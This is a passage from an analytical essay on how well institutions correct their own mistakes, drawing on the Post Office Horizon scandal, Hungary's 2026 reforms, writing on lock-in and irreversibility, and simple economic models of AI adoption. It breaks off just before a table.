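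Tracing the cause was much harder. Under the old paper accounts, a postmaster with a shortfall could go back through the books. With Horizon, Fujitsu held the detailed records, and the Post Office controlled most requests for them. Post Office investigators generally treated a shortfall as proof that money was missing and looked for the person who had taken it. Williams finds that senior and junior Post Office staff knew, or should have known, that the original system could make such errors, yet the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

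A postmaster who contested the figures in court faced a legal rule that favoured computer records. Until April 2000, English prosecutors who relied on such records had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, considered this requirement burdensome, and Parliament voted in 1999 to abolish it. Courts then presumed that a computer was working unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and Fujitsu held the evidence a postmaster needed.

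The Post Office often prosecuted postmasters itself. English law lets private organisations bring criminal cases, so the Post Office could investigate an alleged theft, decide on the charges and run the prosecution while also being the supposed victim. Some postmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting so that the Post Office would drop a theft charge, and so no jury examined the software in their cases.

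Civil courts were no easier for someone acting alone. Lee Castleton, a postmaster from Yorkshire, disputed a shortfall of about £26,000 and represented himself because he couldn't afford a lawyer. He lost in 2007, and the judge ordered him to pay the Post Office's costs of roughly £321,000, which bankrupted him. Anyone else thinking of challenging Horizon could see that they risked bankruptcy too.

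### The outside routes that worked

The complaints carried more weight once somebody collected them. In May 2009 the magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven postmasters, and that November Alan Bates and other campaigners formed the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance. Under pressure from Members of Parliament, the Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight in 2012, who reported defects in Horizon the next year. Also in 2013, a barrister warned the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer had failed to disclose known bugs when he gave expert evidence. The Post Office soon stopped bringing prosecutions based on Horizon, but it kept defending the convictions it had already won.

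After the Post Office closed a mediation scheme for postmasters in 2015, about 555 campaigners sued it together in the High Court, backed by a commercial litigation funder that took a share of any winnings. As a group, they could afford their own computer expert and force the release of Fujitsu's internal error records. The Post Office fought hard, and in March 2019 it asked the judge, Mr Justice Fraser, to step down for bias, but he refused.

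The claimants got their finding on 16 December 2019, in the High Court's *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd*. The judge held that Horizon had been "not remotely robust" between 2000 and 2010, according to Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020). According to a Post Office board paper on the judgment, the judge also found a "material risk" that bugs had caused the shortfalls, and found that Fujitsu could edit branch accounts remotely under "inadequate" controls. A jury that had known about the remote access might have wondered who had changed the figures.

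Even this victory corrected very little at first. The Post Office had settled for £57.75 million a few days earlier, but legal fees and the funder's share left only about £12 million for all the claimants. A civil judgment also doesn't overturn a criminal conviction. Courts overturned the first convictions in 2020, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026). The Court of Appeal quashed 39 more in April 2021, but four years after the judgment, courts had cleared only about a tenth of those convicted.

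The deadlock broke in January 2024, when ITV broadcast *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, a drama about the campaign. The facts had hardly changed since 2019, but now millions of voters knew them. Their outrage led to legislation to clear the victims, according to Southern Riverina News' *Suffering of UK Post Office scandal laid bare in report*. Within a week of the last episode, the prime minister promised a law. On 24 May 2024 the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act quashed hundreds of convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland at once, and Scotland passed its own act soon afterwards.

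Compensation has been slow but substantial. By 30 September 2026 the government had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Other parts of the correction are unfinished, because the 2024 act left out cases brought by the government's welfare department, which prosecuted about 100 postmasters for benefit fraud. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* found in July 2026 that the review of those cases was still progressing slowly.

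Nobody responsible has yet stood trial. *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* (Rowe) reports that in late 2026 the police were focusing on 15 suspects and had interviewed 12 of them. The police may not have their case files ready until late 2027 or early 2028, and they won't set out a timetable until the inquiry publishes its final report. The inquiry can't publish until Sir Wyn Williams has warned the people he intends to criticise and considered their replies. In July 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026) said that the five remaining volumes were still "some months away". The warnings are fair to the accused, who deserve the hearing that postmasters didn't get, but some victims will probably die before the process ends.

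### Did Horizon weaken correction or exploit old weaknesses?

Most of the weaknesses existed before Horizon. The Post Office had long prosecuted its own workers, and its contracts already made postmasters responsible for losses. Parliament changed the rule on computer evidence for reasons unrelated to Horizon. Some branches also used an earlier accounting program, Capture, between 1992 and 2000. According to Lloyd, the consultancy Kroll found in 2024 that Capture was probably faulty too, and the government now runs a compensation scheme for its victims as well. If Capture caused similar injustices, the conditions for them existed before Horizon.

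But Horizon made some of those weaknesses worse. It put the records that postmasters needed under Fujitsu's control. Convictions also discredited the people who knew most about the faults, since a newspaper or an MP would hesitate to trust someone convicted of theft. And every conviction gave the Post Office more to lose by admitting the truth. In 2000, an admission would have meant an embarrassing repair bill, but by 2013 it would have meant reopening hundreds of criminal cases. This resembles Collingridge's entrenchment, except that the obstacle was the organisation's reputation and finances more than its technology.

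However, the Post Office couldn't close Computer Weekly, dismiss Mr Justice Fraser or stop Parliament from legislating. Horizon therefore looks more like a shielded harm than a self-entrenching one, although the delay was long enough to ruin many of its victims.

The answer to the sixth question, whether the institutions can repair themselves, is mixed. Reform has come mainly from outside the Post Office, and long after the damage. The Post Office no longer prosecutes its postmasters, and its chair admits in *We apologise unreservedly* that it "did not listen to postmasters". The Ministry of Justice began consulting on the computer presumption in January 2025. Williams has recommended a permanent public body to compensate people wronged by public institutions, so that officials needn't design a new scheme after each scandal. Yet postmasters still use a version of Horizon, and Williams warns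 that earlier assumptions about its reliability may no longer be fully justified.

### Many checks, one source of evidence

Williams estimates that only about 7.5% of the postmasters prosecuted were acquitted, even though the process was meant to protect them by requiring an investigator, a prosecutor, a defence lawyer, a judge and a jury to look at each case.

Suppose five checks each miss a false accusation half the time. If they fail independently, all five will miss it in about 3% of cases (0.5^5). If all five rely on the same faulty printout and nobody questions it, they will all miss the false accusation in half the cases. Horizon was much closer to the case of the shared printout. Each conviction also seemed to confirm that the system worked, which made the next jury's mistake more likely.

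Moving the prosecutions to another body would not have been enough. Public prosecutors brought the cases in Scotland and Northern Ireland, and they also secured wrongful convictions because most of those cases relied on the same data. A separate prosecutor can resist pressure from the Post Office, but still needs a way to check whether the money is missing without relying on that data.

The routes that finally worked had their own evidence or power. Journalists and campaigners compared complaints from different branches. The group claim had outside funding and access to Fujitsu's error records. ITV could reach voters without the Post Office's permission. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry started without the power to compel witnesses but gained it in June 2021, according to its timeline. Having several routes also mattered. After mediation collapsed, the campaigners sued, and Parliament intervened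 when the appeals moved too slowly.

Extra routes for correcting mistakes take time and money, and they give guilty people more chances to escape. Ministers accepted that the 2024 act might clear some postmasters who really had stolen. A worse government could also abuse parliament's power to overturn hundreds of verdicts at once, for instance to free its own supporters. So a society shouldn't add as many appeals as it can.

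An analyst can list the routes available at each stage of noticing and undoing a mistake, then check whether one organisation could block them all or one bad source of evidence could make them all fail. This may reveal a simple fix. In the Post Office Horizon case, a rule that anyone who uses computer records in court must also hand over the system's log of known errors would have given each defendant some of the evidence that 555 claimants later had to sue to get.

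## Second step: decide which kind of harm it is

After listing the people and institutions that would notice, trace and undo a mistake, the analyst next determines what a particular harm does to them. The analyst can classify most harms by asking five questions in order.

1. Is correction capacity lower than it would have been without the harm? The comparison is with what would otherwise have happened. If a country had ten newsrooms and two were about to close anyway, an attack that leaves it with five has cost it three. If capacity is no lower, the harm is value-destroying when institutions can put the mistake right, and shielded when an older weakness stops them.
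2. Does reversing this harm depend on the institutions it damaged? A minister who dismisses half the food inspectors makes the next contamination harder to catch. But nobody needs a food inspector to notice the cut or restore the budget, so this harm is capacity-reducing without being self-entrenching.
3. Can anyone else do the damaged institutions' work? A substitute needs power as well as knowledge. A foreign newspaper can reveal that a medicine is contaminated, but it can't order a recall.
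4. Would the harm last or grow if nobody pushed any further?
5. Does anyone gain from the harm, and has it given them the power to defend it?

A harm is self-entrenching if it has disabled the institutions needed to reverse it, nobody can replace them, and it lasts even if nobody does anything more to cause it. It can last without anyone defending it, although a defender makes recovery harder. For example, a country that stops training toxicologists for thirty years may have nobody left who can tell that it needs them, even though nobody gains much from their absence.

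The hospital cyberattack fails the first question. The censorship law fails the third if judges can still strike it down, but passes all five if ministers control the courts. Using the law against people campaigning for its repeal doesn't count as a further push, because the law itself gave ministers that power. It would count if ministers had to keep finding money elsewhere to suppress the press.

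Entrenchment can also grow. The philosopher William MacAskill gives an example in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. Suppose the leaders of a world government can very probably hold power for ten years, and they use that time to secure another twenty, then another forty. MacAskill calls this *lock-in escape velocity*.

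Leaders are much more likely to stay in power if each period is twice as long as the last. If they have a 90% chance of surviving each period, and the periods last 10, 20, 40 and 80 years, they have about a 66% chance of lasting 150 years (0.9^4). If every period lasts only ten years, the chance is about 21% (0.9^15). *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) adds that shallow entrenchment can deepen in the same way without anyone planning it, so the point of no return may come early. The scenario is a thought experiment, and one reader replied that it seems to hold the leaders' motives constant. For the fourth question, it is a reason to check whether each extension of power is longer than the last.

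Almost every harm lowers correction capacity a little, so any cut-off for the first question will be partly a matter of convention. One workable rule is to ask whether the institutions will fully recover before they next face a similar mistake. A hospital that loses a week of records usually will. Analysts should apply the rule to a series of harms as well as to each one, because a local paper can lose its court reporter one year and its council reporter the next without either loss looking serious.

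### Irreversible harms and self-entrenching harms

People often call a harm irreversible when they mean it will be hard to stop. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time only runs forwards. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working can't get the afternoon back. In *Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2010) finds the idea just as poorly defined in other fields, including medicine and public health.

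Here a harm is irreversible if nobody can restore what it destroyed. Whether it also entrenches itself is a separate matter, as these four examples show.

| | Doesn't entrench itself | Entrenches itself |
|---|---|---|
| **People can restore what was lost** | A software error overcharges customers. The company finds it and refunds them. | A law lets ministers close any newspaper. Parliament could repeal it in a day, but nobody can safely campaign for repeal. |
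| **Nobody can restore what was lost** | A cyberattack shuts hospitals and thirty patients die. Engineers and police can still work to prevent the next attack. | A ruler kills everyone who might have replaced him. |

Stalin's Great Terror comes close to the last example. It killed around a million people between 1936 and 1938, according to Forethought, and rid the Communist Party and civil society of opposition to Stalin. Yet he died in 1953, and three years later his successor denounced the purges. So self-entrenching harms can end. MacAskill argues that death has always limited how long any ruler's values last, and he worries that future technology could remove that limit.

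Sunstein thinks people who warn of irreversible harm have two different ideas in mind. One is *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose a government can pay to leave a marsh undrained for five years while scientists find out whether it protects a town from floods. If there is a 10% chance that draining it would cause £200 million of damage, the delay is worth up to £20 million. But this assumes that the scientists will report the danger and ministers will listen. If there is only a 50% chance that both will happen, that figure falls to £10 million. A harm that lowers correction capacity reduces the value of many such options at once, which is a good reason to count it separately from the loss of any one marsh.

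Sunstein's other idea is that some losses, such as the extinction of a species, are different in kind from anything that might make up for them, though he doesn't claim they are infinitely bad. A patient's death is surely such a loss for her family, who would rightly object to anyone who called the hospital attack "recoverable" to reduce what they are owed. The victim of a recoverable harm is no less wronged than the victim of a self-entrenching one, so the classification should not affect blame or compensation.

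### When a disaster takes the institutions with it

Some harms are so large that they destroy the institutions that correct a society's mistakes. A pandemic that kills a third of a country's people also kills judges, reporters and laboratory staff. It is a capacity-reducing harm even though nobody aimed the virus at them, because the first question is about effects.

The harm may not be self-entrenching, because survivors usually want to rebuild and few people gain by stopping them. If the damage is confined to one region, neighbours can also send help. Recovery depends heavily on whether enough experts remain to train replacements. Two remaining epidemiologists can train more, but a country with none, and no access to foreign ones, may have fallen below its recovery threshold for this kind of problem.

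Real cases are hard to classify. The earthquake that struck Haiti in 2010 destroyed the parliament building and most of the ministries, and the country's institutions have since deteriorated further. But they were already weak before the earthquake, so part of the later trouble looks like a shielded harm.

An analyst should classify the government's response separately from the harm that prompted it. Suppose terrorists kill 3,000 people, and parliament reacts by letting the police detain anyone without trial. The attack may be value-destroying while the detention law is self-entrenching, and treating them as one harm would hide that parliament had a choice. MacAskill expects leaders to have strong incentives to secure their power, at least temporarily, during rapid technological upheaval. He adds that tools such as widespread surveillance could help them reduce some of the dangers. A government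 can therefore easily defend such measures when it introduces them, and people may not ask until later how they could be withdrawn.

### Other ways to rank harms

The most common method is to multiply a harm's severity by its likelihood. A City Journal review of Sunstein's book *Worst-Case Scenarios* cites his view that a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths deserves at least as much attention as a 50% chance of 200 deaths. Both equal 100 expected deaths.

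Sunstein's 2006 article *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, on which his 2008 essay builds, gives extra weight to irreversibility. On the option-value view, regulators should spend more on precautions when waiting for better evidence could permanently rule out a choice.

*Existential risk* is a much narrower category. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as a threat that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. In *The precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord lists three ways this could happen: extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, and an *unrecoverable dystopia*, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form. A worldwide collapse from which people recover is only a "global catastrophe", according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement.

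Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman use a related criterion in *AGI and Lock-in*. They call a feature of the world locked in at a given time if its long-run future was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. MacAskill prefers to speak of persistence. He looks for events that could easily have gone otherwise, have effects lasting for a good part of civilisation's future, and predictably make that future better or worse. He avoids defining lock-in as a state that nobody can leave, because that would exclude cases where rulers could change course but never will.

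These methods can give quite different results. For example, a mid-sized country might face three threats. A cyberattack has a 50% chance of stopping card payments for a week, which would cost £20 billion. A new dam will certainly flood the only home of a rare frog, a loss economists value at £100 million. A bill that would let ministers close newspapers has a 20% chance of passing, after which undetected official failures would cost £5 billion.

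| Way of ranking | Order | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Severity times likelihood | Cyberattack, bill, dam | The expected losses are £10 billion, £1 billion and £0.1 billion. |
| Irreversibility | Dam, bill, cyberattack | Nobody can bring the frog back, parliament would struggle to repeal the law, and banks can restore payments. |
| Existential risk | None of them qualifies | Humanity's long-term potential is hardly affected. |
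| Persistence | Bill, if any | The frog's extinction lasts, but it probably does little to the value of civilisation's future. |
| Correction capacity | Bill, cyberattack, dam | The bill may entrench itself, the cyberattack briefly disrupts investigators' work, and the dam leaves correcting institutions alone. |

Multiplying severity by likelihood could in principle account for a society losing its ability to notice and undo mistakes, but someone would have to put a number on that loss. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) shows how difficult this is. In that study, 272 experts judged how likely 24 AI risks were to cause harm at each level of a severity scale. The top level covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in".

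The experts put the concentration of power and false information among the five most severe risks, along with dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks. But Saeri and colleagues concede in a footnote that their examples may not be equivalent, and that authoritarian lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths. They also asked only about harm up to late 2030, which leaves out most of the damage from anything that lasts for decades. These are reasonable choices for a survey, but they probably make self-entrenching harms look smaller than they are.

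An unrecoverable dystopia is the closest concept in this literature to a self-entrenching harm, and differs mainly in scale. A country that loses free elections for sixty years has suffered a self-entrenching harm, but not an existential catastrophe if the rest of the world carries on. Whether the harm meets MacAskill's criterion would also depend on the country, since a lasting dictatorship affects the very long run mainly if that country dominates the world or keeps a stable share of global power.

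Definitions of existential catastrophe also vary. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves discusses whether to define it as a loss of expected value or a loss of potential. The choice affects how to classify a takeover by a world dictator who might one day step down. His takeover immediately lowers the expected value of the future, but a good future is still possible, so it's less clear that humanity has lost its potential. On the test used here, his takeover is self-entrenching if nobody else can remove him.

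The correction test doesn't measure how large a harm is, so it doesn't replace the other methods. When two harms are both self-entrenching or both value-destroying, an analyst still has to compare their severity and likelihood.

### Hungary and the political use of the charge

Politicians can easily accuse each other of self-entrenchment. In April 2026 Hungarian voters removed Viktor Orbán after 16 years in power and gave Péter Magyar's Tisza party two-thirds of the seats in parliament. Respekt's *Maďarsko ruší státní televizi a rozhlas, chce začít úplně znovu* describes state television under Orbán as so loyal to the government that it was almost a parody of propaganda. Tisza replaced the bodies that ran and supervised it, although Orbán's party, Fidesz, complained that there should have been a debate first.

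In July parliament also amended the constitution to end the term of the president, Tamás Sulyok, an ally of Orbán. The amendment set a retirement age of 70, which would remove four constitutional judges, according to Infobae's *Hungría* (2026). Orbán's own government had cut the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62 in 2012. Interez's *Padla posledná bariéra, Boh ochraňuj Maďarsko, tvrdí Orbán* reports that Sulyok said the change violated constitutional principles but that he had no constitutional means of stopping it. He agreed to sign it, and Orbán declared that the last barrier had fallen. Magyar argued that his reforms would restore the rule of law and stop the old government from keeping its influence after losing an election.

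The five questions help here because people can check the answers. Hungary's president can veto bills or send them to the constitutional court, so removing him and four judges weakens a check on the government, at least until independent successors replace them. The media law, by contrast, is evidence of a stronger check. The opposition nominates three of the nine members of the new supervisory council and professional media organisations nominate another three, according to Digi24's *Sistemul instituțional al mass-media publice va fi în totalitate transformat în Ungaria*. Hungary has also joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office, according to Do Rzeczy's *"Boże, chroń Węgry". Orban reaguje na decyzję prezydenta*, so fraud against the EU can be investigated outside the government's control.

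Magyar's government gains from the amendment, but the amendment also limits members of parliament, including his own, to 12 years, and voters can still remove him. On the evidence from July, the removals were capacity-reducing at worst, and they were part of a programme that repaired a good deal of capacity elsewhere. That judgement should change if Tisza fills the vacant posts with loyalists and then makes itself harder to vote out.

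Orbán's alarm was predictable because he had lost an ally. Criticism from Amnesty International and the political scientist Gábor Török deserves more weight, since neither has an obvious stake in Orbán's return. Amnesty called the pressure on Sulyok unacceptable, and Török warned that frequent constitutional changes set a dangerous precedent.

People can make the same charge against a policy meant to keep options open. MacAskill suggests that a leading country could pause development of the most advanced AI for one month, then extend the pause if it needed more time to think. A reader replied that opponents might see this as a slippery slope to an indefinite ban. An extendable pause is less worrying if it ends automatically unless someone outside the body that runs it votes to extend it.

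### Correction towards what?

A deeper objection is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. In April 2026, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a 2021 Hungarian law that Infobae describes as discriminating against LGBTQ people. By July, Magyar's government had the votes to repeal the law but had not done so. The law's opponents see this as a failure to correct a mistake, but its supporters don't think the law is a mistake.

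An analyst can apply the test without settling that dispute. The analyst only has to ask whether opponents can collect evidence, publish it, win votes and repeal the law, and whether supporters could later restore it by the same means. A society has high correction capacity if either side can undo the other's policy after winning the argument. If only one side can, the analyst should ask what has blocked the other.

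This approach isn't fully neutral, because someone who is certain of a moral truth may see no value in leaving it open to challenge. MacAskill puts their case well when he suggests that it might seem reckless not to lock in good values if fascists could take over later. But fascists can reason the same way about liberals. Popper's answer was to protect only the means of changing everything else, which at least gives people with opposed values something both can use.

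According to an EA Forum summary, Ord calls a dystopia undesired if none of its inhabitants want it, enforced if some do, and desired if most do. In an enforced dystopia, some people defend the system against others, much as ministers defend the censorship law. An undesired dystopia might be an arms race that every country wants to leave but none can leave on its own. Nobody defends it, but it can last because nobody has the authority to end it for everyone.

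A desired dystopia is harder to classify because nobody complains. MacAskill imagines future rulers who can design their subjects' preferences and would therefore need neither censorship nor surveillance. An analyst should find out where the people's contentment came from. If the rulers removed those who would have objected, or created a population that couldn't object, the lack of complaints is no evidence that the society is good. But if people had every chance to hear the case against their society and still chose something terrible, the correction test can't show that they are wrong, and a critic would have to argue from a theory of what makes a society good.

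### How a wrong classification shows itself

The best protection against misclassifying a harm is to write down in advance what would disprove the classification. Someone who calls a harm self-entrenching should name the institution it has disabled and the kind of action that institution can no longer take. If the institution later takes that action against the wishes of those who gain from the harm, the classification was wrong or is out of date.

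In August 2025, Forethought's essay listed Hungary among countries whose leaders had succeeded in entrenching and extending their power. That limited claim was accurate. But eight months later, voters had learned enough without state television to vote Orbán out, which suggests that his hold on the media was not self-entrenching.

Several private outlets tied to Orbán's allies then closed when they lost state advertising. Gábor Polyák, of the media monitor Mertek, told reporters that the owners wouldn't spend their own money because nobody expected Orbán to return. Their hold on the press had depended on constant state support. Sulyok's presidency, by contrast, survived the election without any subsidy, and ending it early took a constitutional amendment. The same government had produced different kinds of harm, so a single verdict on "the Orbán system" would have misclassified some of them.

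An analyst can also take a harm too lightly. Suppose thieves steal a country's tax records, and an analyst calls the theft value-destroying because the courts and newspapers are working normally. Six months later, two reporters investigating a minister receive copies of their own tax returns from strangers and drop the investigation. The theft has given somebody a way to silence the press, so the analyst's answer to the first question was wrong. More generally, an analyst should be suspicious when complaints stop but the damage continues.

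People can also easily blame a recent harm for an old weakness. They can avoid this mistake by looking at a place or period that the harm didn't reach. If a hospital that escaped the cyberattack takes just as long to investigate patients' complaints, the attack probably didn't cause the delay.

A classification that was correct at first can later become wrong. The censorship law may be only capacity-reducing on the day it passes and become self-entrenching a year later, when ministers replace the judge who would have struck it down.

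## Third step: estimate what lost correction costs

The earlier comparison between a cyberattack and a bill to close newspapers assumed that the bill would lead to £5 billion of undetected official failures. An analyst assessing a real bill would have to estimate that figure. Three small models illustrate what it depends on, but their numbers are invented, so they can't supply the estimate.

### Illustration 1: a backlog of mistakes

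Suppose a country makes ten serious mistakes a year, such as wrongful convictions or badly designed benefit rules. Each costs one unit a year until somebody corrects it, and every year institutions correct a share *c* of the mistakes outstanding. If *N* is the number outstanding, then

dN/dt = 10 − cN

The backlog stops changing when corrections match new mistakes, at N = 10/c. With c = 0.5, the backlog settles at 20 mistakes, and the average mistake lasts 1/c, or two years.

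Now half the inspectors and court reporters lose their jobs, and c falls to 0.25. The backlog rises from 20 toward 40, following N(t) = 40 − 20e^(−0.25t). At first hardly anyone notices, because it has only reached about 24 after a year.

Ten years later a new government restores c to 0.5. The extra cost of the bad decade has two parts:

- While c was low, the backlog exceeded its old level by 20(1 − e^(−0.25t)). Added up over ten years, this comes to 200 − 80(1 − e^(−2.5)), or about 127 units.
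- On the day of the repair, 18.4 extra mistakes are still outstanding. They last another two years on average, which adds about 37 units.

The total is about 163 units, more than a fifth of which falls after the institutions have fully recovered.

This decline does more total harm than a cyberattack that causes 100 units of harm in a week, although the cyberattack would look much worse because the decline never adds more than 18.4 units in any one year. A one-off loss of 200 units, however, is worse than the whole bad decade. If the government had restored c after a single year, the extra harm would have been only about 11 units. Ten years of weak correction do nearly fifteen times as much harm as one year because the backlog has time to build up.

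If nobody ever restores c, the extra cost rises toward 20 units a year and stays near that level. Its total present value is about 431 units at a discount rate of 4% a year and about 926 at 2%.

A faster flow of mistakes has much the same effect as weaker correction. Suppose c stays at 0.5, but officials adopt a new tool and start making twenty mistakes a year. The backlog again rises toward 40. Ten years of this add 200 units, because 100 extra mistakes each last two years. An analyst who sees only a growing backlog therefore can't tell whether the country needs better inspectors or fewer mistakes.

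The model also overestimates how well institutions cope, because it assumes they correct twice as many mistakes when the backlog doubles. Real inspectorates have fixed budgets. If the country can correct at most twelve mistakes a year, it can keep up with ten new ones a year, but with twenty the backlog grows by at least eight every year, without limit. The share corrected then keeps falling, even with no cuts to the number of inspectors.

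### Illustration 2: a recovery threshold

In the backlog model, a new government restores correction capacity from outside. In practice institutions often repair each other, as when a court reinstates an inspector or a newspaper exposes a corrupt judge. A country with few working institutions has fewer left to do this. To model that, let c now be correction capacity as a fraction of its undamaged level, and let it change like this:

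dc/dt = r c (c/A − 1)(1 − c)

*r* sets the speed of change, and the next term is *c* because existing institutions do the repairs. The middle term is positive when *c* is above *A* and negative when it is below, so *A* is the recovery threshold. The last term, 1 − *c*, slows repair as institutions approach full strength. Ecologists use equations of this form for animal populations that die out once they become too small.

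With A = 0.3 and r = 0.2, a shock that cuts capacity to 0.5 leaves the country above the threshold. c recovers at about 0.033 a year at first and returns to 0.9 in a little over eight years. A shock that cuts capacity to 0.25 leaves the country below the threshold, and c falls at about 0.006 a year.

People could easily miss such a slow decline. A survey that measures capacity to within 0.02 would take about three years to confirm it. Just after the shock, outsiders needed to raise capacity by only a little over 0.05 to get the country back above the threshold. After ten years, c is down to about 0.15, and they need to raise it by about 0.15.

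It is hardest to tell which way a country is going when it is closest to the threshold. At 0.31, capacity rises by about 0.0014 a year, and at 0.29, it falls by about the same amount.

The equation assumes a threshold, so the model is not evidence that real countries have one. With A = 0.2, the country at 0.25 would recover by itself. The model only gives a reason to keep some distance from a threshold whose position nobody knows. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) draws a similarly cautious conclusion in the solution to a climate exercise, where an uncertain tipping point justifies earlier action but the result should not be turned into a universal numerical multiplier.

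### Illustration 3: the value of being able to stop

A society that can stop a bad project can reasonably try more projects. Suppose a project yields 5 units now and later either gains 10 or loses 30, with equal chance. If a loss is coming, people find out just before it happens, in time to stop the project.

If institutions always stop the project after bad news, it is worth 5 + ½(10) + ½(0) = 10. If they can never stop it, it is worth 5 + ½(10) − ½(30) = −5. If they stop it 40% of the time after bad news, it is worth 1. In general, the value is 15*q* − 5, where *q* is the chance that they stop it after bad news, so the project is worth starting only if *q* is above one third.

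Suppose q then falls from 40% to 30%. The value of the same project drops from 1 to −0.5, so a sensible investment becomes a bad one. The damage to institutions also lowers the value of every similar project in the country.

q can fall to a third even when institutions work fairly well. If each of the five stages of correction works 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five work 33% of the time (0.8^5), and the project has a tiny expected loss.

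Institutions can also stop good projects by mistake. If they act on 40% of bad news but also cancel one good project in five, the value falls from 1 to 0. Inspectors who halted every project would have a perfect q but would still be a burden, because they would stop all the good projects too.

### Quasi-option value

The reasoning behind the undrained marsh goes back to the economists Arrow and Fisher. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), they considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness when development can't be undone and nobody yet knows what the land is worth. They showed that a decision-maker who expects to learn more should put extra value on preserving the land, even if they don't dislike risk. They called this extra value *quasi-option value*.

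The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a government that can keep a forest or clear it for farming. Keeping the forest yields 320 over two periods if it proves valuable, but only 60 if it proves ordinary. Waiting and then clearing it yields 140 in either case.

Suppose the forest is equally likely to turn out valuable or ordinary. Clearing it now is worth 200 and promising to keep it forever is worth 190 on average, so an analyst who compares only these two choices would clear it. But a government that waits to find out can keep a valuable forest and clear an ordinary one, which is worth 230 on average. Quasi-option value is the gain from waiting over the better of the two immediate commitments, which here is 30.

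In 1974, the French economist Claude Henry similarly found that people who expect better information before their next choice should commit themselves less today. This result is now known as the *irreversibility effect*. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) found strong support for it in its subjects' behavior.

There is an informational reason to delay a decision only when its outcome is uncertain, it is hard to reverse, and people can learn more by waiting. But waiting can also do permanent damage. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where delay avoids spending that can't be recovered but allows warming that can't be reversed.

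Economists still argue about how general the effect is. The original results covered all-or-nothing choices and cases where benefits rise in proportion to the investment, and later work suggested that the effect often fails elsewhere. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, replied that their predecessors had mistaken sufficient conditions for necessary ones. They accept two exceptions but consider them unusual. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the effect also fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between years.

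As with the marsh, waiting helps only if the government acts on what it learns. If a logging company controls the ministry and will get the forest cleared whatever the scientists find, waiting is worth only 140, and the government would do better to clear the forest at once. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how firms adopt AI, takes related conditions from earlier work on investment. A later decision counts as a real option only if someone has a credible right to make it, the possible loss is limited and the choice is meaningful. Parliament's formal right to repeal the censorship law would hardly meet these conditions.

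### Does news come from waiting or from use?

In the project from the third illustration, suppose a year's delay would reveal whether the project is harmful. Waiting gives up the 5 units but avoids the loss, so it is worth ½(10) = 5. Starting now is better only if q is above two thirds. But if people can discover the harm only by running the project, they learn nothing by waiting. Waiting is then worth zero, and they should start if q is above one third. With q at 40%, they should therefore wait if a delay would reveal the harm, and start if only running the project would.

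This is the main disagreement in the economics of adopting AI. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that society learns simply by letting time pass. A new technology improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous, in which case some industries that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. The paper suggests that schools may be unable to give up language models even after finding that they harm learning.

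In this model, an industry should adopt the technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss. The planner calculates the expected loss by multiplying together the chance that the technology is disastrous, the yearly rate at which such a disaster would strike, the chance that the industry can't switch back, and the discounted damage. Correction capacity affects the chance that the industry can't switch back. Halving that chance halves the expected loss and justifies earlier adoption.

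Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should start slowly and speed up later, because a disaster seems less likely with each year that passes without one. In their example, the chance of a disaster is initially 20%, a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, and half the industries that adopt the technology would be unable to switch back. Adoption should take about 40 years if the technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

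A more capable technology should spread more slowly, but only when the potential damages are large. It does more damage when it goes wrong, and when most of its benefits lie far in the future, a short delay gives up only a small part of them. In industries where the damage would be small compared with the output, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

The calculation also assumes that everyone hears about a disaster when it strikes. Under that assumption, by Bayes' rule, 20 years without a reported disaster should lower a 20% suspicion to about 8%. If institutions would report only half of all disasters, the same 20 years should lower it only to about 15%. A country with weak reporting could therefore adopt too fast even while following the model.

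The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that people often can't discover AI's harms in a laboratory. A laboratory might show that students can cheat with a chatbot, but not how teachers and students would adapt over several years. His model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so if half the economy adopts, people have a 50% chance of discovering the harm.

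The table applies his assumptions to invented numbers. AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, a harmful AI also does damage of 3, and the second period counts 90% as much as the first. Each entry is the share of the economy that should adopt AI in the first period.

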